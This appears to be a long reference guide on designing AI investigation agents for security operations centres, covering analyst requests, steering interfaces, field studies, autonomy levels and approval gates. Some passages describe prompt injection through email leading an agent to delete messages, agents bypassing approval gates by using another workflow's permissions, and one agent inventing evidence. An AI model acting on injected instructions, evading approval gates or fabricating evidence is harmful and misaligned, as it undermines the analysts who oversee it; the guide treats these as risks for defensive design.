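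The zlib and Linux searches make it doubtful that current models need the kind of help HaCRS requested. Hints about where to look may still be worth giving, since they take an expert very little effort. Calif's hint also contributed to organising, because it changed what the model examined.

Written guidance also helps at the selecting stage. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless someone tells them what counts as serious for a particular project. Documents describing a project's security assumptions and severity criteria reduced false positives, in one case "dramatically", though the firm gives no figures. If a maintainer documents that a setting is unsupported, they don't have to explain it in reply to every report.

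### Writing a good request

A machine that can produce thousands of findings can also ask thousands of questions, so it should ask only those worth a person's time. HaCRS and the PHP team's advice to people who report flaws suggest four rules for asking, which apply equally to an agent investigating an alert.

The request should contain one question that the recipient can answer. An analyst can answer "Is this employee travelling today?" in a few seconds, but "Please review this incident" leaves them to work out what the agent needs. The agent should first look up anything it can find with its own tools. If the question involves a choice between trade-offs, as with PHP's possible fixes, the agent should send it to someone with the authority to decide.

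The request should also include the context needed to answer it, and little more. Daubois asks for the smallest script that triggers a problem, the PHP version and details of the system it ran on. Above all, a report should explain the impact, including what an attacker controls and would gain. People often leave this out, even though it determines the severity. Long and dramatic reports slow the team down. For a security alert, a sentence or two and a link to the original log entry are often enough. The agent should leave out its own verdict if it can, so the analyst isn't tempted to agree with it.

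The person should be able to see what their answer changes. HaCRS workers saw their score rise when they reached new code. An investigation agent can state beforehand what it will do after each possible answer, then show afterwards that it did so. Stating this beforehand also exposes questions that aren't worth asking yet, such as whether an employee is travelling when the agent would run the same searches either way.

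Finally, people need a way to decline. Someone who has only "yes" and "no" buttons may guess, and the agent will treat the guess as a fact. "I don't know" should be a normal answer. Each request should also have a time limit, after which the agent tries someone else or continues with the question open. The agent should never count silence as a "no". If many people decline the same kind of question, the designers should rewrite or remove it.

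In the forwarding-rule incident, the agent's request could look like this:

| Part of the request | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Please review this sign-in." | "Is this employee travelling today?" |
| Context | Every log entry for the account | "The account signed in from a country where it has no history. A new forwarding rule appeared 20 minutes later." |
| Effect of the answer | Not stated | "If not, the next search will examine the forwarding rule. If so, it will compare the sign-in with the travel booking." |
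| Way to decline | "Approve" or "Reject" | "I don't know", with the option to name someone who might |

The agent must also choose a safe way to ask. If it emails the employee, an intruder who controls the mailbox could reply that the trip is genuine. The agent can avoid this by phoning the employee or messaging their manager, as long as it doesn't take the phone number from an email in the same mailbox.

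## Designing an interface for steering an investigation

An agent can get one fact from a person with a well-written request, but the agent chooses which fact to ask for. To choose what the agent examines, an analyst needs a view of the investigation while it can still be changed, and controls for changing it. The most detailed record of analysts using such controls comes from the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues did their fieldwork.

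### The companion and its controls

The two embedded researchers first used their agent, called the Companion, on their own tickets. For the last four months of the fieldwork, they opened it only to other analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, since a novice might miss its mistakes. The language model ran on a machine inside the SOC, so no log data left the network. The agent's tools could read data but not change it. A badly steered run therefore wasted an investigation but did no other harm, so it was reasonable to let analysts experiment.

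An analyst started a run by entering a ticket number or pasting in an alert. The screen showed each reasoning step, tool call and raw response as it arrived, and kept them all afterwards. The run ended with a draft report in the SOC's usual format. The analyst could then add context, ask for more searches, branch the conversation to try another interpretation of the evidence, or change the agent's instructions and run the ticket again. The agent had already chosen its first round of searches by then, so an analyst who wanted to influence those had to edit the standing instructions before the run.

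Banstola and colleagues analysed 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026, comparing the agent's draft with the report the analyst filed. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the tickets.

### What reached the closing report

Analysts kept some or all of the agent's text on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the agent's proposed action and recommended none. A tool that counted only accepted text would greatly overstate how often analysts followed the agent.

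The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct how each verdict fared:

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | Closed as harmless | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of those changes made the case less serious. They overturned none of the 38 "harmless" verdicts. Those may all have been right, but a wrong one would have been the most serious kind of error, and the study could not have detected it. Bono's phishing trial gives some reason to worry about such errors. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed far more of the attacks it had labelled harmless than the control group did, though they accepted its false alarms about as often (54% against 48%, a difference that could be chance).

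In the seven outright conflicts, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the agent. In that case, a computer had contacted a legitimate service that shows users their own internet address. Some malware uses such services, so the alert's reference section linked to a page about one malware sample. The agent treated that sample as though it were on the computer. The other six were matters of judgement, and five of them depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a rule that had flagged its traffic. In four of the cases the firewall had already dropped the traffic, which the analysts took as a reason to close the ticket.

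### The fact that no tool held

The tunnelling alerts account for 15 of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as harmless. Each alert looked odd by itself, and one included a warning that a known group of attackers uses the same service to control infected machines. The agent could not have learned from any reputation service or log how common tunnels were among the university's students.

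The analysts knew only a base rate, though. Any one tunnel was very likely to be harmless, but to identify one that an intruder had opened, someone would have to find out who owned the machine and perhaps ask them. Not all of the analysts wanted to allow the service, either. One told the agent to "change the report to block trycloudflare", the domain that these tunnels use.

On 26 tickets, including the tunnelling ones, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and recorded the activity as harmless. If they had good reasons, deleting the uncertainty made the report clearer. But a later reader would see a confident verdict with no sign that it rested on a general impression of student behaviour. An interface could prompt analysts for a one-line reason, such as "closed on local knowledge: student tunnels are common here". The next analyst could then question that reason, and the team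 could count how many cases depended on it.

### Screenshots of the source

The agent's first version gave its lookup results as text in the report. They were correct, but analysts didn't want to use them, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then added a hidden browser that opened the page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft report.

Analysts had always put such screenshots in their own reports. Screenshots also settled whether the model had invented a result. In text the model wrote, an invented result looked just like a real one, but the model could not produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the page itself.

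Analysts' use of the agent rose sharply after the change. They ran almost no tickets through it in the first four weeks, but 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets after the change.

Only three tickets came before the screenshots were added, so comparing drafts from before and after is nearly worthless. The rise in use is better evidence, because three tickets in four weeks suggests that analysts were avoiding the tool. But analysts were also getting used to the agent, and the researchers were still improving it. Use rose again after another revision in mid-July. It seems safe to say that analysts wanted the screenshots and that the screenshots helped adoption, but how much they helped is unclear.

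A screenshot proves what a page contained, but not that the page is relevant to the case. In the malware error, the agent looked up the sample and would have found a real page describing real malware, but nothing linked that sample to the computer in the alert. A good evidence display therefore needs to link each claim to its source, and each source to the machine, account and time under investigation.

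### Where the steering happened

The researchers expected analysts to correct the agent in conversation, but analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets. The most common requests were for raw evidence (six tickets) and for a different format or length (five). In some messages, analysts redirected the work by pointing out skipped steps (four tickets) or asking for a wider search (two).

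Analysts discarded the draft's text on four of the 17 tickets with follow-up messages to the agent (24%), compared with six of the other 91 (7%). People are more likely to message an agent that has gone wrong, and some drafts could not be fixed, so the messages themselves probably didn't make the drafts worse.

Analysts did most of their steering before the case began. They wrote their own named sets of instructions and switched between them, and 55 tickets ran under one of these. Banstola and colleagues compared them using "draft reuse", a score for how closely the words of the draft match those of the filed report, regardless of order. A report written from scratch still scores about 50% because it mentions the same addresses and alerts.

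| Instructions | Tickets | Median draft reuse | Mean draft reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the more analysts shaped the agent's behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output, and that this made them more productive.

### Other explanations for the high reuse

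The middle row of the table complicates that conclusion. The revised default changed only the report's layout, not the tools, their order or the rest of the procedure. Yet median reuse was 24 points higher than under the original default, compared with 28 points higher under the analysts' own instructions. The revised default was tested on only fifteen tickets, and they came late in the study, when analysts were used to the agent. Still, the analysts' instructions covered both investigation routines and layout, and layout alone might explain much of the improvement. In that case, the analysts had mostly taught the agent to write reports the way they liked them, which is useful but isn't co-direction.

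The score also drops little when an analyst cuts whole sentences, because it compares sets of words and reaches its maximum when every word of one text appears in the other. This helps explain why median reuse was nearly as high when analysts deleted the recommendation (94.2%) as when they kept it (97.2%).

Even a perfect measure of reuse would not measure accuracy. Analysts read the agent's reasoning before reaching their verdicts, so their agreement doesn't confirm that it was right, and nobody else reworked the tickets. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent. If they kept the strange ones for themselves, the agent worked on the cases where a standard report was most likely to be enough. The people who wrote instructions may also have been the ones who liked the tool most. One of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which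 could reflect justified trust or the over-reliance that many practitioners fear.

The researchers had the full record of tool responses and noted only one ticket on which the agent had invented evidence, which is one result in the agent's favour.

The time savings are plausible but rough. Two of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and estimated that manual work took them 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively. The third took 20.6 minutes. That analyst reported saving 10 minutes per ticket but had estimated 8 minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the reported saving can only be true if most of those tickets were complex. The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the work involved, and the manual estimates come from memory.

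### Three other studies of analysts and language models

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, most often what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. In 41% of conversations, the analyst asked a single question, and three quarters of the rest had only two or three.

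Singh and colleagues infer that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves, and they advise designers to show evidence without recommendations by default. The advice may be good, but the 4% is weak support for it. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so asking it for a verdict would have made little sense. Analysts might ask very different questions of a present-day agent that has read the logs. GPT-4's explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so analysts could get a strong hint of a verdict without requesting one. The study did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

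Analysts had more say over the tools in the second study. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, describe how two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC, building tools with its staff. One tool wrote log queries. At first it drew on examples from the vendor's website and one the researchers had written. Queries that didn't draw on the researchers' example were poor, and the tool filled in generic or invented values because it had no field for an alert's details. The researchers added a separate box for log text, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute queries from their own work. Analysts then used the tool more and found it less disruptive.

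Analysts can steer a tool by storing example queries, which shape the queries their colleagues get later. One participant praised this as a way for the team to learn from each other, but a bad example would spread in the same way. Hahn and colleagues collected opinions and observed use, but did not test whether the queries found more of what analysts were looking for. Another tool, for working out the cause of an incident, had an enthusiastic user who had only recently joined and began each investigation with it "to get an approach", which means that much of the investigation's structure came from the tool.

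*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied a later step, writing the incident summary, in experiments with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Hahn and colleagues, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts worked on the summary with the model, it took them less effort and the result was more readable and consistent. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether joint work gives a better product, but the analysts could not steer the investigation because it was already over.

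| Study | What people could change | Main measure | Independent check of investigation verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banstola and colleagues | Instructions, context, further searches | Reuse of drafts and verdicts | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Their questions | Types of query | No |
| Hahn and colleagues | Design of the tools, stored examples | Use and opinions | No |
| Kramer and colleagues | The summary | Effort and quality of the summary | Not applicable |

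*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI for investigations that use public information. It lists as an open question how different degrees of autonomy affect accuracy and completion time. A designer therefore has to combine field evidence about what analysts use, experiments on agents working alone, and argument.

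### An interface specification

The following specification is this reference's own. It has six features:

| Feature | What the analyst can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | Add, drop or reorder searches before they run | Mostly design argument |
| Competing explanations | Compare the evidence for each and add one | Tests on agents, and a small study of people |
| Evidence linked to its source | Open the page or log entry behind a claim | Field evidence of use, not of accuracy |
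| Missing evidence | See which searches found nothing and what nobody has checked | Tests on agents, and single cases in the field |
| Redirection without restarting | Change course and keep the evidence so far | Design argument, with some support from tests on agents |
| Record of what each change altered | See which later steps followed from an instruction | Design argument |

The plan should be a short list of questions, each with the log or tool needed to answer it. The companion had no such list for individual cases. The main support for including one is Gulati and colleagues' finding that early information is usually more useful than late information. In the study by He and colleagues, participants' edits to plans had mixed results, and nobody has shown that analysts who know the network would do better.

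A list of competing explanations gives the analyst something to choose between other than "accept" and "reject". In the forwarding-rule incident, it might look like this once the analyst has told the agent that the employee is in the office:

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Not yet checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee is travelling | Worked from abroad twice last year | Analyst met the employee at the office this morning | Travel bookings |
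| A VPN routes the traffic abroad | Employee is in the office | None so far | Whether the address belongs to a VPN provider |
| An intruder controls the account | A new forwarding rule appeared 20 minutes after the sign-in | No failed logins beforehand | Where the rule sends mail, and which words it looks for |

The last column shows what to do next, and the table has no overall verdict for the analyst to agree with. ContextBuddy has a similar display, but it provides only weak support for this design because its test with non-experts covered the whole system, including the suggestions of what to examine.

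Experiments on agents suggest that challenges work best when they come from outside the original line of reasoning. Tsegai and colleagues tested two designs in which an agent checked its own decision within the same conversation. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and the other corrected 25 but reversed 132. Their own system, in which a second agent challenges each proposed decision and a third judges between the two, corrected 31 wrong decisions and reversed no right ones. These tests involved no human input, so they don't measure what happens when an analyst types "are you sure?", but they do suggest that the question is a poor way to steer an agent. The analyst would do better to name a search that could prove the agent wrong.

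Links to evidence have the best support from the field. Screenshots suited the university because analysts needed pictures for their reports. For a log search, the interface should show the query, the period it covered and the rows it returned, with a note on how each row connects to the case.

The same display should include searches that found nothing. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, agents often treated an empty result as a sign of safety, and a person can't notice this if the report omits those searches. At the university, one analyst saw from a screenshot that a search had found nothing because the agent had looked in only one log, and told the agent so. On 12 tickets, analysts manually supplied a device, a user or other details that the agent's tools had failed to find. Hahn and colleagues included a section for data gaps and assumptions in their cause-finding tool and instructed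 the model to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing. It is unknown whether analysts act on such a section.

Letting analysts redirect a run saves repeated work. University analysts restarted 14 tickets in a new thread, nine of them with different instructions, and one analyst said the agent could be slow to produce a report. In the system by Tsegai and colleagues, the third agent can request another round and specify what to look for, and the next round builds on a ledger of everything found so far. An analyst could use the same mechanism. But sometimes the agent's interpretation is the problem, and continuing the conversation would preserve it. The interface should therefore also let analysts start a new thread that keeps the raw evidence and drops the agent's conclusions.

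After each instruction, the record should list the searches that the agent added, dropped or moved, and any change in the verdict. In the forwarding-rule case it might read: "Examined the forwarding rule first, at the analyst's request. Added a search for other mailboxes that forward to the same address. Found one. Verdict: malicious." If the list is empty, the analyst knows that the instruction had no effect. The tools at both embedded sites logged prompts and outputs, but readers of such a log have to work out for themselves what each instruction changed. For important cases, the system could also run the original plan in the background and compare the results, which is practical when the tools are read-only. One comparison proves little, because an agent can give different results on two runs of the same plan.

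### Blind spots in standing instructions

Standing instructions let an analyst steer many cases with the effort of steering one, but any mistake in them affects all of those cases. During one case, a university analyst told the agent that everything ending in the university's own web domain "is not malicious". This could well have been right for that single alert, but as a standing instruction it would make the agent trust any university machine that an intruder had taken over, on every ticket it applied to. The reports would look complete because the agent would have no reason to mention what it had skipped. A second opinion from a colleague who had copied the instructions would have the same gap.

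The evidence on layout suggests storing instructions about how to write reports separately from instructions about how to investigate, as a safeguard. Analysts can freely set the length, order and style of their reports. Rules about which searches to run, what to ignore and when to stop affect what the team can detect, so a second person should approve them. Each rule should also include the reason for it and the alerts it covers. For example, an analyst could replace "Ignore tunnelling alerts" with "For tunnelling alerts from student housing, note that tunnels are common there", which gives the agent the base rate but leaves it free to find an exception.

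Before saving a rule of this kind, the team can rerun some closed cases under it, including a few real attacks. If the agent classifies one of those attacks as harmless, the rule is too broad. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the rule is safe, because the closed cases may not include an attack that the rule would hide.

### The cost of attention

Each of the six features gives the analyst more to read, and the agent's main benefit at the university was saving time. Suppose the agent saves 7 minutes per ticket, which is roughly the difference between one analyst's median time and that analyst's estimate for manual work. At 100 tickets a day, that saves 700 minutes. Suppose also that reading a plan takes 30 seconds, going through the explanations and missing evidence takes 3 minutes, and the agent's verdicts divide as they did at the university, with about 35 tickets harmless, 37 uncertain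 and 28 malicious.

| What analysts read | Minutes a day | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, on every ticket | 350 | 50% |
| All plans, and the details of uncertain tickets | 161 | 23% |
| The same, plus the details of 10 random "harmless" tickets | 191 | 27% |

The table excludes further investigation of malicious tickets, which an analyst would have to do under any option. The second option's apparent efficiency depends on the agent being uncertain whenever it is wrong. The third adds half an hour of checks, done without seeing the agent's verdict, to catch cases where the agent was confidently wrong.

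Reviewing plans can become as routine as approving permission prompts, so the interface could show a plan only when it differs from the usual one for that type of alert or when the case involves an important account or machine. The other plans would remain one click away. This would reduce the 50 minutes spent on plans, but it would miss the cases in which the usual plan is wrong.

Reading is also less of a burden on analysts when it replaces other work. An analyst who can see the query and its result doesn't have to repeat the search, as the doubtful analyst did before the tickets included screenshots. On 51 of the 108 tickets, analysts added at least one screenshot of their own, so the agent had not collected everything they wanted. A designer could start with those additions, because each one shows something an analyst thought was worth the time to find.

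## Setting approval rules for response actions

The university's agent could only read data, so its mistakes did little more than waste time. An agent that can isolate computers or delete email can do harm that remains after someone discovers the mistake, so a team needs rules for when it may act without approval.

Many teams have no approval rules. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy.

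### Reversibility, reach and the cost of delay

A team can sort response actions by whether someone can undo them, how many people or systems they affect, and what it costs to wait. The starting rules below are this reference's own:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Cost of delay | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one forwarding rule | Yes, in seconds | One mailbox | High: mail is leaking | Act first |
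| Isolate one office computer | Yes, in minutes | One user | High if an intruder is active | Act first, within limits |
| Block a web address for the whole company | Yes, in minutes | Everyone | Varies | Ask first |
| Isolate a patient monitor | The connection, but not a missed alarm | Patients and staff | Varies | Ask first |
| Wipe a computer | No | One user, and the evidence | Low once someone has isolated it | Ask first |

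The patient monitor example shows that undoing a change may not undo the harm it caused. The last row shows that a team can often reduce the harm from delay by splitting a response in two. Isolation stops the intruder, so the wipe can wait until a person has reviewed the case.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser's matrix is a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI system's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. It uses five levels of autonomy, adapted from a standard for self-driving cars:

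| Level | What the AI system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| L1, Advisory | Recommends and drafts | Carries out every action |
| L2, Supervised | Performs the action | Approves each action first |
| L3, Conditional | Acts alone within set limits | Handles the exceptions |
| L4, Independent | Acts alone | Audits the actions afterwards |

In a shorter version for SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because L3 is the first level where the system can act without a person approving each action.

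A level applies to one kind of action, so the same agent can have several levels. Zeltser distinguishes Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete actions. An agent might read mailboxes at L4 but delete messages at L2. If one action combines two kinds, such as changing a system and notifying a supplier, the lower of the two levels applies.

Zeltser classifies an action as a Write if the AI system could reverse every change itself, in the same system and without a saved copy, and as a Delete otherwise. Isolating a computer is a Write because the AI system can reconnect it. Purging a mailbox is a Delete. Moving a file to quarantine is also a Delete, since restoring it depends on a copy that the security product eventually discards. So is killing a process, because it destroys the contents of the process's memory, which may be the only evidence of an attack.

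These classes don't measure harm. Strictly speaking, resetting a password is a Delete, since the agent can't restore the old one, but the user only has to choose another. Isolating a patient monitor is a Write, even though it could endanger the patient. Zeltser therefore has the team set the level separately, based on how much damage a mistake could do and whether someone could undo it before the damage spreads.

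Each row records five decisions: the autonomy levels, the person accountable for the AI system's actions, the gate (where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action), the remaining risk with the safeguard that limits it, and the events that reopen the decision, along with an expiry date. A row for removing phishing emails might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Remove phishing emails that have reached mailboxes, starting from a detection or an employee's report |
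| Autonomy | Read L4, only in mailboxes that received the reported message. Delete L2, by moving messages to a recoverable quarantine. Send L1, drafting notices to employees |
| Accountable person | SOC manager |
| Gate | An analyst approves each removal. The email administrator approves any that affects more than 50 mailboxes |
| Remaining risk | An employee misses a genuine message, or an attacker's email tricks the agent into removing one. The quarantine keeps messages for 30 days, and the help desk can restore them |
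| What reopens it | The removal of two genuine messages in a quarter, or a change of model. A clean quarter is grounds for considering L3, for up to 20 copies of one message. Expires after six months |

The supervised start, the quarantine, the two-message trigger and the review after a model change come from Zeltser. The other entries are invented.

This agent reads email from strangers, who can hide instructions in it. This attack, called prompt injection, could trigger any action the agent can take without approval. For workflows like this, Zeltser recommends keeping costly or hard-to-reverse actions at L2 or below, or imposing tighter limits if they must run at a higher level. The agent's read access also needs limits, because hidden instructions could lead it to search mailboxes unrelated to the case.

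The promotion rule can overstate an agent's reliability. At L2, a genuine message is removed only if the agent proposes removing it and the analyst agrees, so a quarter without mistaken removals partly reflects the analyst's judgment. The team should also count the proposals that analysts refused. Small samples can mislead too, since an agent that makes 20 removals without a mistake could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 14%.

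When a row expires, every grant above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row. This includes grants for reading, so the phishing agent would need approval for each search. Zeltser intends this friction to encourage prompt renewal. A busy SOC might find it hard to tolerate during an incident, which is a good reason to set the renewal date for a quiet time of year.

### An academic scale with the same five levels

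Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapted their levels from the same driving standard, and the numbers mean nearly the same things. At Level 2 a person approves important actions, and at Level 3 the system handles routine cases alone. The main difference is in how a task gets its level. Mohsin and colleagues use a formula:

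*autonomy = 1 − (a × complexity + b × risk) × (1 − trust)*

Complexity, risk and trust each range from 0 to 1, and *a* and *b* are weights. Trust rises with the system's past performance and the clarity of its explanations, and falls as the system's uncertainty increases. A result of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 to Level 3, and 0.9 or more to Level 4.

In this formula, trust can cancel risk. For example, suppose isolating a patient monitor has complexity 0.3, risk 0.9 and trust 0.9, with both weights at 0.5. Autonomy is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94, so the system would isolate the monitor with minimal oversight. With full trust, every action gets full autonomy, however dangerous it is. The formula also gives −1 when trust is 0 and complexity, risk and both weights are 1, although autonomy is supposed to stay between 0 and 1. It is more useful for showing which factors raise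 or lower autonomy than for setting permissions.

Mohsin and colleagues also define human involvement as 1 minus autonomy. This definition doesn't account for someone who sets tight limits in advance and then lets the agent work within them. That person does little in any single case but greatly influences all of them.

The academic framework lists phishing removal and computer isolation as examples of Level 3, whereas Zeltser starts both at L2. The two approaches differ less in practice than this suggests, because Mohsin and colleagues also advise starting with limited autonomy and extending it as the system proves reliable. In the matrix, however, only the accountable person can raise a level, even when the system has a good record.

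Neither scale has a term for the cost of waiting.

### Acting first or waiting

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an intruder controls an office computer. If so, waiting for approval costs 50,000 because the intruder reaches other machines. If not, isolating the computer costs 5,000 in lost work.

*expected loss avoided by acting first = 0.3 × 50,000 = 15,000*

*expected cost of acting first = 0.7 × 5,000 = 3,500*

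The agent should isolate the computer and let a person review the decision afterwards, for an expected gain of 11,500. With these costs, acting first is better whenever the chance of compromise is above about 9%. The team should estimate that chance from its records of how often similar detections turned out to be real, since an agent's stated confidence may be badly wrong.

Different costs reverse the answer:

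| Action | Cost of delay if compromised | Cost of acting wrongly | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer | 50,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3,500 | Act first |
| Isolate a patient monitor | 50,000 | 200,000 | 15,000 | 140,000 | Wait |
| Wipe a computer that is already isolated | 1,000 | 20,000 | 300 | 14,000 | Wait |

Money is a poor measure of harm to a patient, and the table understates the case for waiting. Isolating a monitor interrupts care even if an intruder does control it. A person can first phone the ward and have staff bring another monitor, which makes isolation much safer.

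The wipe comes out worse mainly because isolation has already removed most of the urgency. A wrong wipe also does permanent harm, whereas a later review can end a wrongful isolation. The 5,000 for the office computer is based on a quick review, and the cost will be higher if nobody looks until Monday.

The length of the wait matters as much as the action. If the 50,000 is the damage from a two-hour wait and it builds up evenly, each minute of waiting adds 125 to the expected damage, so waiting is better if someone answers within 28 minutes. A SOC that always has an analyst on duty during the day could reasonably have the agent ask first then and act first at night. Damage doesn't always build up evenly, though. If an intruder does most of it in the first minute, even a prompt answer comes too late to prevent it.

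The 28-minute limit also holds only if the approver spots every false alarm. If the approver spots only half, the expected saving falls from 3,500 to 1,750 and the limit falls to 14 minutes. Because people get used to approving prompts, a slow approval gate can easily cost more than it saves.

Mistakes can also come in batches. If a faulty detection rule flags 200 healthy computers at once, isolating them all costs 1,000,000. In Zeltser's example, a promoted isolation agent may isolate at most five workstations per incident without approval. That cap would fail here if each computer counted as a separate incident, so a team should also limit isolations per hour across all incidents. The hourly limit would also help against an attacker who deliberately triggers detections to get computers disconnected.

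### What a usable gate contains

When the agent does have to ask, the approver needs more than a button. The following specification is this reference's own. In the forwarding-rule incident, the agent has disabled both forwarding rules and now proposes to disable the two employees' accounts:

| Part of the gate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Disable sign-in for two named accounts and end their open sessions |
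| Expected effect | Any intruder loses access. Neither employee can approve this afternoon's payments |
| Evidence | The sign-in records and both forwarding rules, fetched directly from the mail system |
| Alternatives | End the sessions and require new passwords, or disable only one account |
| If nobody answers within 10 minutes | End the sessions, leave the accounts enabled and page the on-call lead |
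| Expiry | The approval lapses after 30 minutes, or if the list of accounts changes |
| Undo | The help desk can enable either account in one step |
| Enforcement | The agent can request the change, but only the account system can make it, after a recorded approval |

The approver should see the evidence directly, not through the agent's summary, because an agent that has misread the case will usually write a summary that fits its mistake. Listing alternative actions lets the approver redirect the response as well as refuse it. Choosing one may also be faster than refusing and waiting for a new proposal.

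An approval request needs a default answer that a person has chosen in advance, in case nobody responds, but a question about a fact should have no default. For an irreversible action, the default should be to do nothing. For containment, it can be a smaller step that gives the reviewer more time, provided the agent already has permission to take it.

The action may also need to expire. In *Why Automated Response Needs a Safety Harness*, a post for the security company Abnormal AI, Archer (2026) argues that any access policy a system applies automatically should expire and reverse itself. Archer also recommends testing a new rule against 30 days of past sign-ins to see which legitimate users it would have blocked. Automatic reversal suits a policy that might lock out innocent people, but it suits isolation less well because it could reconnect an infected computer. For isolation, the timer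 should alert a person instead.

Finally, software has to enforce the approval requirement. An instruction such as "never delete without approval" is only text, and the agent may follow conflicting text hidden in an email instead. To hold deletion at L2, Zeltser would remove the agent's permission to delete messages permanently and have the email product queue each request until a person approves it. Few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, Zeltser advises lowering it.

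An agent can also get around a gate by using permissions meant for another workflow or agent. If an agent works in several workflows, Zeltser recommends giving it a separate identity for each, which it can't choose for itself. With a shared identity, the most permissive row governs everything the agent does. An agent also shouldn't gain authority by passing work to another agent, so one that may only draft messages must not be able to hand its draft to one that sends them. A script should need permission for every action its code takes, and if nobody can predict its effects, a person should inspect and approve each run.

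ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* (2026) describes an emerging model in which an agent must stop and obtain a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk operation. The signature can prove who approved exactly which change, but not whether that person thought about it.

### The dispute over scaling approvals

Security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 called for human oversight of high-risk actions, along with task-specific permissions and audit trails (IANS, *Black Hat*, 2026). Other leaders think approval is already too slow. In *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026), Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, says this is true of many defensive processes when the attacker is an AI agent. The article also reports that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds.

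The volume of requests can also be a problem. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* describes a hypothetical company whose agents perform 5,000 operations a minute, of which 5 in 10,000 need approval. That is 3,600 requests a day. If each took a minute, two or three people would have to be answering them at all times. Okta sells access-control software and assumed both figures, basing the first on AI providers' usage limits. A company that made most of its deletions recoverable would have far fewer requests to answer.

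Much of the disagreement goes away once the two sides specify which actions they mean. Speed is a strong reason to isolate an office computer without waiting for approval, and the calculation above also favours acting first in that case. It is a weak reason to delete data permanently without approval, because deletion seldom stops an attack that isolation wouldn't. Irreversible actions should also be rare enough for people to consider each one. If they aren't, the workflow should probably be redesigned before more approvers are added.

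The harder cases are urgent actions with a wide reach, such as disconnecting an entire site while ransomware spreads. Either waiting or acting on a false alarm could be disastrous. A team can decide beforehand what evidence would justify the action and who may authorise it outside working hours. Zeltser cites a related scheme by Rob Fuller, the Standing Authority Matrix, which approves small, reversible actions in advance, each with a named approver and a documented way to reverse it. The agent can then act immediately, within limits that a person has had time to consider.

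People who favour technical limits over approval often want those limits to depend on context. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that a broad role gives an agent too much power. For example, an attacker who subverted a logistics agent that can move parts between warehouses could make it send sensitive components to an unwatched loading dock. The article proposes granting access according to what an agent is doing and why. But an attacker who has misled the agent may also control the reason it gives. Fixed limits on destinations, amounts and numbers of machines are harder to evade with a false reason.

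Organisations that rely on recovery also need to be able to recover, and many haven't checked whether they can. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Of the 19 with agents in production, none let them take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI, and 11 admitted to gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done. In an ISACA poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident.

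The survey is small, but it suggests that some organisations treat approval as a substitute for recovery. They need both, since an approver will sometimes approve a mistake. Restoring the agent won't reverse the changes it has already made to records and transactions. Before moving any action to L3, a team can have the agent perform it on a test machine, then time how long people take to notice and undo it.

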